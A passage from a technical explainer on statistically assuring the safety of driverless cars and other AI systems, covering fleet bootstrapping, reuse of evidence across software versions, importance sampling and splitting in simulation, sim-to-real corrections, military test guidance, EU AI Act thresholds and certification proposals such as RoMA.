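Bishop and colleagues give the example of a developer who is 80% confident in a car and accepts a 10% risk of an accident at each stage. The factor is again three. One car drives for the first month, three for the second, and nine for the third. If the fleet has no accident in these 13 car-months, it may drive another 39, which is a little over four months for nine cars. The example assumes an 80% chance of at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, because nobody can seriously claim an 80% chance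 that a complex car's software is perfect. That accident rate is close enough to perfection for the first 100 car-months.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate and the factor is three, one safe year supports only one more year. With a factor of five, five safe years support another 7.2 years, or 4.5 if the factory suddenly quadruples its output. A manufacturer can use this calculation to decide how quickly to expand.

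Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, rejected this approach in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). In Koopman's view, bootstrapping from test miles, arguing that software is "probably perfect" and releasing software updates gradually all expose other road users to undue risk. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), call it unsafe to test a car's safety with no driver in it. Koopman would decide when to expand based on the strength of the safety case.

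The objection is strongest at the start. Before the first mile there is no safe operation to build on, so a developer with 80% prior confidence can be only 80% confident that no accident will occur. People on the road bear the remaining risk, which the formula does not reduce. A trained safety driver would reduce it, but the miles would then be weaker evidence about the car alone. Later on, bootstrapping is compatible with a safety case, because the calculation can be one of the arguments in the case and can show that a planned expansion is too fast.

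Bishop and colleagues limit the method to early operation of ordinary cars, or to vehicles with simple tasks in closed places such as mines. In their model, a single accident removes all confidence. They consider this reasonable for a fleet that has an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres, but even a safe fleet will eventually have an accident.

### Evidence from older versions

Most driverless cars receive new software long before they have driven 69 million miles. The strictest response is to count only trials of the current version, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires. The opposite extreme is to pool the trials of all versions, which is safe only if the new version is certainly no worse than the old ones.

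A simple compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of 0.2, 1,000 failure-free trials from development would replace 200 of the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit. However, testers rarely have a way to measure what the weight should be. If the developers never drove at night, their trials provide no evidence about night driving at any weight.

Growth models instead treat the earlier failures as a trend. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight such models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the car to its human driver. Their best estimate of the typical distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend using these forecasts to plan tests but not to make safety decisions. If the latest update made the car worse, the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure.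 Disengagements also depend on the drivers, who may step in less readily as they come to trust the car.

In Zhao and colleagues' own method, the assessor also states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old. In the 2020 study's example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

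The same formula applies to the 830-trial example. Suppose the old version passed its 830 trials and the developers then retrained the model.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 242 |
| 90% | 1,455 |
| 80% | 2,190 |

At 90% confidence, the new version needs more trials than the old one did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the old version met the target, but starts with only a belief that the new version is no worse than the old. The opponent may assume that if the new version is worse, it just misses the limit. If the original reasons for the 90% belief still apply to the retrained model, the assessor can start again from that belief and run 830 trials. A separately checked safety subsystem could be such a reason, provided that it catches any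 new kinds of mistakes the retrained model makes.

Comparing both versions on the same inputs can help to justify a figure, but 99% is hard to justify. Retraining changes many parameters at once, and an improvement on average can hide a new fault in a rare situation. A long clean record for the old version doesn't remove this doubt. Beyond a certain point, it even increases the number of trials the new version needs, because the opponent can assume that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not.

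In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give a method for reusing evidence from past operation when the surroundings change. They leave software updates to future work. Their example is a car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, which they take to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Here, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon adds little, because it cannot show whether summer brings problems of its own.

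### Driving conditions and dependent trials

Peter Popov, who works at the same university as several of the method's inventors, doubts that the method is always conservative. In his keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) objected that it uses a single accident rate for all conditions, from sunshine to heavy rain. He compared the method with a model that has a separate rate for each of five driving conditions and tracks how often each occurs. After 500 miles without an accident, the method was slightly more optimistic than the detailed model. After two accidents in 500 miles, it was so pessimistic that Popov considered it useless.

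In the detailed model, unlike the simpler one, the estimated accident rate can rise when a fleet with no accidents begins to drive more often in conditions where testers have little data. This warning is a good reason to record conditions, but the detailed model needs a complete prior for every condition, which conservative inference was meant to avoid. *CUBICS* (2026) also uses a separate failure probability for each driving situation, but for machine-learning components.

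Salako and Muhammad reply that the method guarantees the lowest confidence only among priors that use the same data and the same model of failures. Popov's result would have been conservative if the calculation had included the conditions. They concede that leaving out detail can make the method dangerously optimistic, and they demonstrate this with a safety monitor that either lets a car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger.

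This distinction makes no difference while the monitor has no failures. If it fails once and the log does not record the type of failure, further clean trials can restore the assessor's confidence. But if the log shows a missed danger, the opponent can suppose that good monitors only ever raise false alarms, so this monitor must be bad. No number of clean trials will then restore confidence, unless the assessor has evidence that even good monitors sometimes miss a danger. The assessor would thus reach a more favourable conclusion with the less detailed log. To prevent this, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest result.

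They also tested the assumption that trials are independent, which the formula shares with the ordinary zero-failure test. In their example, an assessor who has some doubt about independence becomes more confident as clean trials accumulate, but after a certain point confidence falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the monitor is good, or that the car has spent the whole time in easy conditions, and under the worst prior the second explanation becomes increasingly likely. Testers cannot distinguish the two by driving more miles of the same kind, so they would have to drive in harder conditions.

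## The Michigan simulation of rare crashes

In a simulator, testers can make driving conditions as hard as they like for a driverless car and still calculate how often it would crash in ordinary traffic, if they keep track of how unusual those conditions are. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with simulated drivers trained to challenge the car under test. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in March 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported that their method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer tests than ordinary simulation.

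### Importance sampling

In an ordinary simulation, testers let the traffic behave naturally, run the car through it many times and count the crashes. As in the RAND calculation, precision depends on the number of crashes, and a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100. If the car crashes in one run in a million, the testers need

n = 1 / (0.1² × 0.000001) = 100 million runs

In almost all of them, nothing happens. Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. Testers draw situations from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and multiply each failure by a weight:

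weight = probability of the situation in real use / probability of the situation in the test

Suppose a single number x describes how sharply another driver cuts in, and x follows a standard normal distribution. The car crashes whenever x exceeds 4.753, which happens once in a million draws. If the testers instead draw x from a normal distribution centred on 4.753, half of the draws produce a crash. The weight of each crash is

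e^(−4.753x + 4.753²/2)

or about 12 millionths at x = 4.753 and 0.1 millionths at x = 5.753. The average weight of a crash is two millionths, and since half of the draws are crashes, the estimate comes out at one in a million. The unequal weights cost some precision. If draws without a crash count as zero, the average squared weight is 6.41 times the square of the crash probability, and a 10% relative standard error requires

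n = (6.41 − 1) / 0.1² ≈ 540 draws

### Simulated drivers that challenge the car

Real traffic involves many drivers who each make many decisions. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision the testers alter, so even small changes compound. If each altered decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 of them multiply it by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and a handful of runs would dominate the estimate.

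Feng and colleagues therefore let most of the simulated traffic drive naturally. They started with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Its standard drivers never crash, so the team replaced them with models fitted to large datasets of real driving. Ten times a second, these models assign a probability to each driver's 33 possible manoeuvres, which are lane changes to the left or right and 31 levels of acceleration and braking. A formula identifies the driver who most endangers the test car and that driver's most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, while all the other drivers continue to follow the fitted models.

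Suppose the driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 such moments, and the network raises this to one in ten. The weight of the run is then divided by 1,000 if the driver cuts in, and multiplied by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if not.

The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The reward is higher when the weighted results vary less. At most moments, no manoeuvre by another driver could cause a crash, so the training data contain almost nothing to learn from. The team therefore deleted the harmless moments and joined the dangerous ones together, which explains the word "dense" in the title. They first tried this on a simpler task, training a network to cause as many crashes as possible. The network made no progress with ordinary training, but it learned the task after the team removed 99.3% of the time steps.

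### The speed-up

The baseline was the same simulator with natural traffic, where the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs of a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The team wanted a 90% interval of plus or minus 30%, which requires (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes, or 190 million runs. In the trained traffic the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, but the number of runs needed fell only by a factor of 2,100, to 91,000. Those runs contain about 290 crashes, but the crashes have unequal weights, so together they are only as informative as 30 crashes in natural traffic.

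| Test | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
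| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The team also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic to check that both methods gave the same crash rate. The two rates agreed within the precision of the comparison. But at that rate, so many tests produce only about 37 crashes, so the check could easily have missed a bias of 20%. The comparisons for separate types of crash are even less precise.

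### A real car among virtual ones

For the last two rows of the table, the team drove a Lincoln sedan with open-source driving software around two empty test tracks in Michigan. A computer simulated the other traffic and sent the position of each virtual car to the Lincoln by radio. The Lincoln braked and swerved in response to the virtual cars, and it could "crash" into them without damage.

These tests covered the software's decisions and the real car's steering and brakes, but not the car's ability to detect other vehicles, because it received their positions directly. Feng and colleagues also concentrated on road layout and moving vehicles, and left weather and other conditions for later work.

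The speed-ups of more than 100,000 are not comparable with those from simulation. The full driver models would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the researchers used simplified ones. Nobody drove 25 million laps in natural traffic for comparison. The number of laps needed depends on the crash rate, so underestimating that rate would make the speed-up look too large.

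Later researchers have used the same learning method to generate adaptive test traffic, as in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024).

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Importance sampling can give badly wrong results if the testers do not know every way the system fails. Suppose that in the example with x, the car also crashes when x is below −4.265, perhaps because it responds badly when the driver ahead pulls away. x falls below that value ten times in a million, so the true crash rate is 11 in a million.

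The testers know only about the cut-ins and draw 10,000 values from the distribution centred on 4.753. The chance that a given draw falls below −4.265 is about one in 10¹⁹. They will therefore report a crash rate of about one in a million, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.95 to 1.05 per million. More draws would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The method is still mathematically unbiased, because a draw in the missing region would have a weight of about 50 trillion, but in practice such a draw never occurs.

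The Michigan team encountered a version of this problem when the network generated its own training data. The network could learn to avoid crashes that made the estimate vary, and the tests then underestimated the crash rate. The researchers fixed this by collecting the data under a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance. Their final method also keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. However, it raises the probability of only one driver's manoeuvre at a time, so crashes that require two drivers to act unusually at the same moment will remain harder to find.

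### Splitting

Splitting makes rare failures common without changing the probability of any manoeuvre. Testers divide the path to failure into stages, such as the gap to the nearest car falling below 20 metres, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. When a run reaches a stage, they save the simulator's complete state. They then start many new runs from the saved states, with fresh random numbers, and count how many reach the next stage. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes these steps for failures in communication networks. The failure probability is the product of the shares of runs that reach each stage from the one before.

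If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the failure probability is one in a million. With M runs per stage, and treating the stages as independent, the relative variance is

6 × (0.9/0.1) / M = 54/M

A 10% relative standard error requires M = 5,400, or 32,400 runs in total, compared with 100 million in an ordinary simulation.

Testers don't have to fix the stages in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also covers an adaptive version, in which testers keep a fixed share of the runs, those that came closest to failure, and set the next stage at the level all of those runs reached. A related method, subset simulation, makes small random changes to the situations that came closest to failure and keeps only the changed versions that still reach the current stage. This is useful if the simulator has no randomness of its own, since copies of a run would all end the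 same way. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that subset simulation can be badly inaccurate with too few samples per stage.

The stages must also reflect how failures develop. The size of the gap is a good measure for a rear-end crash, where the gap shrinks step by step, but a poor one for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, because the run goes from harmless to fatal without passing through the earlier stages. *From Research to Practice* (2026) found that engineers who test driverless cars already use subset simulation and similar techniques, but have difficulty with situations that involve many variables.

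### Searching for the edge of failure

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a third approach in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Testers first look for the region where failures occur. In DNV's example, a car is following another when the one in front suddenly brakes. Whether they collide depends on their speeds and the distance between them.

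The testers run a few simulations and fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's result. DNV uses a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The testers then run the simulator at the parts of the predicted boundary between safety and failure where the surrogate's predictions are least certain, update the surrogate, and repeat. Once they have mapped the dangerous region, they draw some of their test runs from it and the rest from ordinary conditions. They then weight the results and calculate an upper confidence bound.

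The ordinary runs limit the error that a bad map can cause. If they make up half of all runs, no weight can exceed 2, so a failure in an unexpected place cannot change the estimate as much as it could in the example with x. The testers will still miss such a failure unless it occurs in one of their runs.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) present the method's mathematics and two tests in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. For the following car, they started with a set of speeds and distances that a simple model classified as safe, then simulated a car with much weaker brakes. It crashed in 0.845% of cases, nearly all at the edge of the set, and the estimate converged much faster than with ordinary sampling. The second test used a simulated drone that had to stay within certain heights. The surrogate missed some of the drone's failures, so the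 researchers drew only 15% of the runs from the mapped region. After a million runs, the upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 1.37%.

The gain was small, and for much rarer failures the method can be worse than an ordinary test. With 15% targeted runs, the lowest 95% bound the formula can give after N runs is about 10/N. To support a limit of one in a million, testers would need at least 10 million runs, whereas an ordinary zero-failure test takes 3 million. For a guarantee that holds wherever the failures lie, testers have to rely on ordinary runs in the unmapped region. They can get the large savings of the Michigan study only if they trust that their sampling scheme covers the important failures.

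One compromise is to deliberately draw the dangerous region too large, so that any error makes the system look worse than it is. The slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) discuss this option. The approach is safe only if the enlarged region contains all the failures.

### The gap between simulator and road

All of these methods estimate how often the simulated car crashes in simulated traffic. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, separate the possible errors. The group, which includes Feng and Liu from the Michigan study, proposes that developers should prove that a system's residual risk is below a stated limit. It is enough to show that

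simulated failure rate + sampling error + error from the simulated system + error from the simulated environment < limit

Suppose the limit is one crash per million trips, the simulated rate is 0.4 per million, and the three errors are at most 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The total is 1.2, which is above the limit, so the proof fails. Unlimited simulation would remove the sampling error of 0.1, but the total would still be 1.1.

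He and colleagues also suggest proving mathematically that the system never fails in some simple situations, and sampling only the others. Their analysis finds that this reduces the sampling error but not the other two errors. They propose ways to study those two, such as comparing simulated and real scenarios, but acknowledge that both are hard to calculate. "Provable" is therefore more an aim of the proposal than something anyone can achieve for a driverless car today. Developers would also need a new proof after every software update, a problem for which He and colleagues know of no effective solution in practice. Faster simulation would at least make the statistical part quicker to repeat.

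Errors in the simulated traffic are sometimes easy to correct. If new data show that real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumed, analysts can recalculate the weights of the runs they already have, because each weight contains the natural probability of the manoeuvre. Recalculating the weights can't correct for things the simulator leaves out, such as glare or a worn tyre.

### Correcting the estimate with paired tests

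Suppose that a simulated car stops an average of 12 metres short of an obstacle over 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The 95% margin of error for that average is only 0.08 metres, but it doesn't account for differences between the simulated car and the real one. Testers can measure part of that gap by repeating some of the simulated situations with the real car.

The testers choose 20 of these situations at random and repeat them on a track. The real car stops 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle on average, and the differences between the paired results have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The corrected estimate is 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 metres, with a margin of

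2.09 × √(4²/10,000 + 1.5²/20) ≈ 0.7 metres

The factor is 2.09 instead of 1.96 because there are only 20 pairs. The margin is about nine times as wide as before, but it now applies to the real car. If the real car's results also have a standard deviation of 4 metres, the 20 track runs alone would give a margin of 1.9 metres. The simulator helps because it predicts which situations are harder, even though its average is wrong. If the differences between simulated and real results varied as much as the real results, the simulator would not narrow the margin.

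Paired tests are much less helpful for rare crashes. If the real and simulated cars agree on whether there is a crash in all 20 tested situations, they could still disagree in up to 14% of all situations. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million pairs, as many runs as a zero-failure test of the real car.

Testers can do better by choosing pairs from situations that are dangerous in the simulator. Suppose these make up ten in a million ordinary trips and the simulated car crashes in a tenth of them, a rate of one crash per million trips. On a track with virtual traffic, the real car crashes in six of 30 such situations. The estimate doubles to two per million, with an exact 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.9. This interval leaves out any crashes in situations that appear safe in the simulator. Testers may not discover those until the car is on the road and they have driving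 records such as Waymo's.

### The Pentagon's guidebook

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, explain why military testers need to combine simulated and real results. Testing learned models takes more data than live trials can supply, and contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work at different levels of realism. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) offers methods for combining these results. The methods are optional, but Pentagon policy requires an official to accredit each simulator, or certify it for a specific purpose. Using the simulator for another kind of test requires a new accreditation, although the earlier evidence can shorten the work.

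The Department of Defense advises testers to decide beforehand how large a difference between simulated and live results they can accept, then plan both sets of tests together so that as many conditions as possible match. The department also distinguishes random variation, which testers can describe with probabilities, from ignorance, which they should express as a range. If nobody knows how slippery the roads will be, testers should run the whole simulation for each plausible value and report a range, such as 0.5 to 3 crashes per million trips. They then widen this range by the mismatch between the simulator and the live tests.

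The guidebook's example has too few live runs to reliably detect even a large difference between the simulation and the real system. The simulated system succeeded in eight of 22 runs and the real one in one of four. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of successes and failures, finds no significant difference, and the Department of Defense concludes that the evidence does not indicate an invalid model. But given the simulated results, only four successes in four live runs would have been significant at the 5% level. If the real success rate were 75%, about twice the simulated rate, that would happen only 32% of the time.

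The Department of Defense recommends planning enough runs to detect a difference that matters, and warns against basing the decision on a significance test alone. One success in four runs gives a 95% interval from 0.6% to 81% for the true success rate, so the testers cannot tell whether the simulator is accurate enough for its purpose.

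## Proposals to certify high-risk AI by statistical test

The Pentagon's guidebook lets testers decide how large an error they can accept. The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar decision to the companies that sell AI systems, even for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Some researchers instead want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability, and want a statistical test to be used to establish whether a system meets it.

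### What the AI Act requires

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording is from *Article 9*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's risk management rules as amended in July 2026. Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The thresholds must be defined before the test, but the Act gives no figures, so in practice the provider chooses them.

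The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but it has no rule on the number of trials or the confidence interval. A provider whose system got 49 of 50 test images right could declare 98% accuracy, although the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).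 Their first harmonised standard for the Act, which covers providers' quality management, appeared in October 2026. Under the Act, a system built to such standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements, so later standards could supply the figures that the Act lacks.

Standards for AI are hard to write, partly because independent laboratories must be able to repeat a test and get consistent results. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* explains that a standard for AI must therefore define how much variation is acceptable. If a system fails 2% of the time and two laboratories each run 300 trials, one could report 1% and the other 3% by chance.

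### The demand for random tests

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) complained in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the draft Act required a huge volume of documentation but no testable level of quality. The final Act still sets no such level.

Nessler and colleagues want providers to describe each application so precisely that someone else could draw random cases from it. For X-ray software, the description might specify the type of machine and how to pick a hospital, a day and a patient at random. The provider would then derive a minimum performance from an analysis of the harm failures could cause. After training ends, testers would draw new cases and compare the system's performance on them with that minimum.

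They reject a permanent official test set, because information about it would eventually reach developers and influence their models. They also reject rules requiring representative training data, because a model trained on balanced data can still work much worse for one group of people, and only a test of the finished model can reveal this. Their method suits a model that stays fixed between assessments, but it cannot establish in advance how a system that keeps learning while in use will behave.

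Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells certification and would benefit from mandatory tests. TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, where Hochreiter works, have developed a catalogue for certifying machine learning. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly. Test cases should stay secret, but outsiders cannot check the verdict if the method is also secret.

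### "Bounding the Black Box"

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems in two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or typing errors, that the system must withstand. The developer then runs a statistical test that computes an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The test uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so an outside body can repeat it without seeing the developer's code.

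The second stage relies on RoMA, a method Levy helped develop. For a single picture of a pedestrian, RoMA creates many randomly disturbed copies and runs each through the model. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores do not follow a normal distribution, RoMA rescales them with a standard formula and checks again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough for the model to choose it.

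Suppose the highest wrong score averages 0.2 over 1,000 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A wrong answer is sure to be chosen if its score passes 0.5, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the scores are normally distributed, this happens in about one in a billion copies. A test with 1,000 trials and no failures would support an upper limit of only 0.3% on the failure rate.

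The difference comes from assuming that the curve holds far beyond the observed scores. Suppose one disturbed copy in 10,000 contains a reflection that hides the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 copies will include no such reflection about 90% of the time, and RoMA will still report one failure in a billion when the true rate is 100,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

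RoMA has done well in comparisons with exact calculations. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its probabilities were within 1% of the exact values, and it took under 16 minutes where the exact method took hours. In a test of language models given text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The larger error, 0.17 percentage points, is small compared with these models' failure rate of about 6%, but it is 1.7 million times a failure limit of one in a billion.

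An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category, such as pedestrians. It draws pictures at random, runs RoMA on those that the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Because it leaves out the misclassified pictures, the average understates the real failure rate. If the model misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed pictures, and disturbances make it miss 0.1% of the others, the average is 0.1% but the real failure rate is about 2.1%. A certificate would need a separate bound for errors on undisturbed pictures.

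Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an imaginary emergency brake for cars. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. If scratches affect 1% of driving, the failure rate with a scratched lens can be 100 times the share of the limit set aside for scratches. Levy and Perl report no test results, and nobody could complete the test they describe. Hoeffding's inequality is as impractical here as it was for the landing system. Even for a model that never failed, a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion pictures, or 73 million years at a thousand pictures a second.

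The example also compares a failure probability per picture with a limit per hour, although a car's camera takes many pictures in an hour. The method is feasible for looser limits. If the average failure rate is 0.2% and the limit is 1%, about 23,400 pictures are enough for 95% confidence.

When the scores do not fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they do, and stating which disturbances the certificate excludes. This undermines the first stage, in which the authority was supposed to set the range. If heavy rain spoils the fit, the certificate will exclude heavy rain, when drivers may need the brake most.

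### Modelling the operating conditions

To obtain weights such as those for glare and scratches, Wiesbrock proposes modelling a system's whole operating domain as classes with probabilities. For a driverless train, the modeller lists everything it could meet and divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Ten properties with four classes each give more than a million combinations, too many to enter their probabilities by hand. Instead, the modeller enters how common each class is on its own and describes how the properties are linked, for example that winter days are colder. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

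Testers draw combinations at these frequencies and fill in exact values. A train in the "fast" class (50 to 150 km/h) might get a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the description into images.

Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of trials. If p₀ is the limit on the failure probability and p is the value that the testers expect, they need

n = [a × √(p(1 − p)) + b × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

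where a depends on the accepted risk of failing a good system and b on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Suppose the limit is 1%, the expected value is 0.5%, and the testers accept a 20% risk of failing the system if it is that good and a 5% risk of passing one at the limit. Then

n = [0.842 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99)]² / 0.005² ≈ 1,990

This system would pass the 299-trial zero-failure test only 22% of the time, but the larger test about 80% of the time. For a train that is allowed to miss a person at most once in 100 million encounters, the same formula gives about two billion trials if the true miss rate is half the limit. Wiesbrock recommends simulation for tests this large, so the result also depends on how realistic the simulator is.

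Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail in any two situations of the same class. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model of the real frequencies is better than none. This argument is reasonable if testers also check how much their conclusion depends on the estimated frequencies.

### Reweighting, and what happens if the weights are wrong

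Testers can use the class probabilities to reinterpret tests that did not follow the operational profile. Suppose a driverless car fails three of 600 tests on clear days and 20 of 400 tests in rain at night. The raw failure rate is 23 in 1,000, or 2.3%. If night rain makes up only 2% of real use and clear days the rest, the estimate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.59%

The reweighted estimate still has sampling error. If the testers compute an exact 97.5% upper bound for each condition and weight the two bounds in the same way, they get an overall bound of 1.6% with at least 95% confidence, so they have not shown that the failure rate is below 1%. If they had drawn all 1,000 tests from the operational profile, they could have expected about six failures and a bound of about 1.2%. But only about 20 of those tests would have been in night rain, too few to measure the 5% failure rate there precisely.

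The 2% may also be wrong. It might come from weather records, which count hours of rain rather than taxi trips, and people may order more taxis when it rains. It might also be a yearly average that is much too low for November, or a national figure that is too low for a rainy city.

| Night rain as a share of use | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound, at least 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | 1.5% |
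| 2% | 0.59% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 0.68% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.95% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.40% | 2.7% |

In this example, a moderate mistake in the weights does little harm, because the estimate stays below 1% until night rain exceeds 11% of use. The weights matter more when failure rates differ more between conditions. If the car failed half of its tests in night rain, raising that condition's share of use from 2% to 4% would increase the estimate from about 1.5% to 2.5%. Providers should therefore publish the results for each condition as well as the average, so that buyers can apply their own weights.

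### Situations missing from the list

A car will also encounter fog and snow, which the example leaves out. Neither reweighting nor drawing more tests from the same list can correct for a situation missing from that list.

Testers can estimate how much is missing with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose they record 3,000 situations at random from real driving and sort them into kinds. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind is

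12 / 3,000 = 0.4%

This is because 12 of the 3,000 records are the only ones of their kind. Each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 2,999, so the chance that the next situation is new should be about 12 in 3,000.

Because the count of 12 is subject to chance, the estimate of 0.4% has a range of roughly 0.2% to 0.7%. If new situations occurred at the estimated rate and the car failed in all of them, its failure rate would rise from 0.59% to about 0.99%. The car will probably handle some of them, but tests of the known kinds of situation cannot show how many.

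The estimate depends on how finely the testers classify situations. If they treat every colour of car as a separate kind, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The records must also come from real driving. A simulator that draws from Wiesbrock's list can never produce a situation missing from it, so applying the estimate to simulated trials would not show whether the list is complete. The estimate also doesn't account for changes in the world, such as a new type of scooter.

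### Safety cases and their numbers

A safety case can combine test results with evidence that failure counts don't provide, such as a proof that the brakes still work when the computer crashes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, one claim might be that a system remains safe after an update. The evidence could include tests of both versions, with an argument for why those tests cover the changes.

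The structure does not guarantee a good argument. In one of Lee and colleagues' teaching examples, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. They don't explain how the score was calculated. If it came from 18 failures in 100 tests, the exact 95% interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.27, so the true failure rate could be above the threshold. A system with a true failure rate of 25% would have 18 or fewer failures in about 6% of sets of 100 tests. With 36 failures in 200 tests, the score would still be 0.18, but the interval's upper limit would be about 0.24, which is below the threshold, and the argument would hold. Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals elsewhere, but this example doesn't include one.

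In their case study, an AI system replaces one of two people who assess bids for government contracts. In 200 artificial cases, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI system and 3.0% without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and slightly better. If the figures are shares of cases in which reviewers disagreed, and the two sets of results are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.3 percentage points. The study can rule out a large increase in disagreement but cannot show an improvement, and agreement does not establish accuracy because both reviewers can be wrong.

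Some researchers assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine these into an overall confidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that high overall confidence requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim. The claims are seldom independent, since one faulty dataset can undermine several of them. Without independence, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%.

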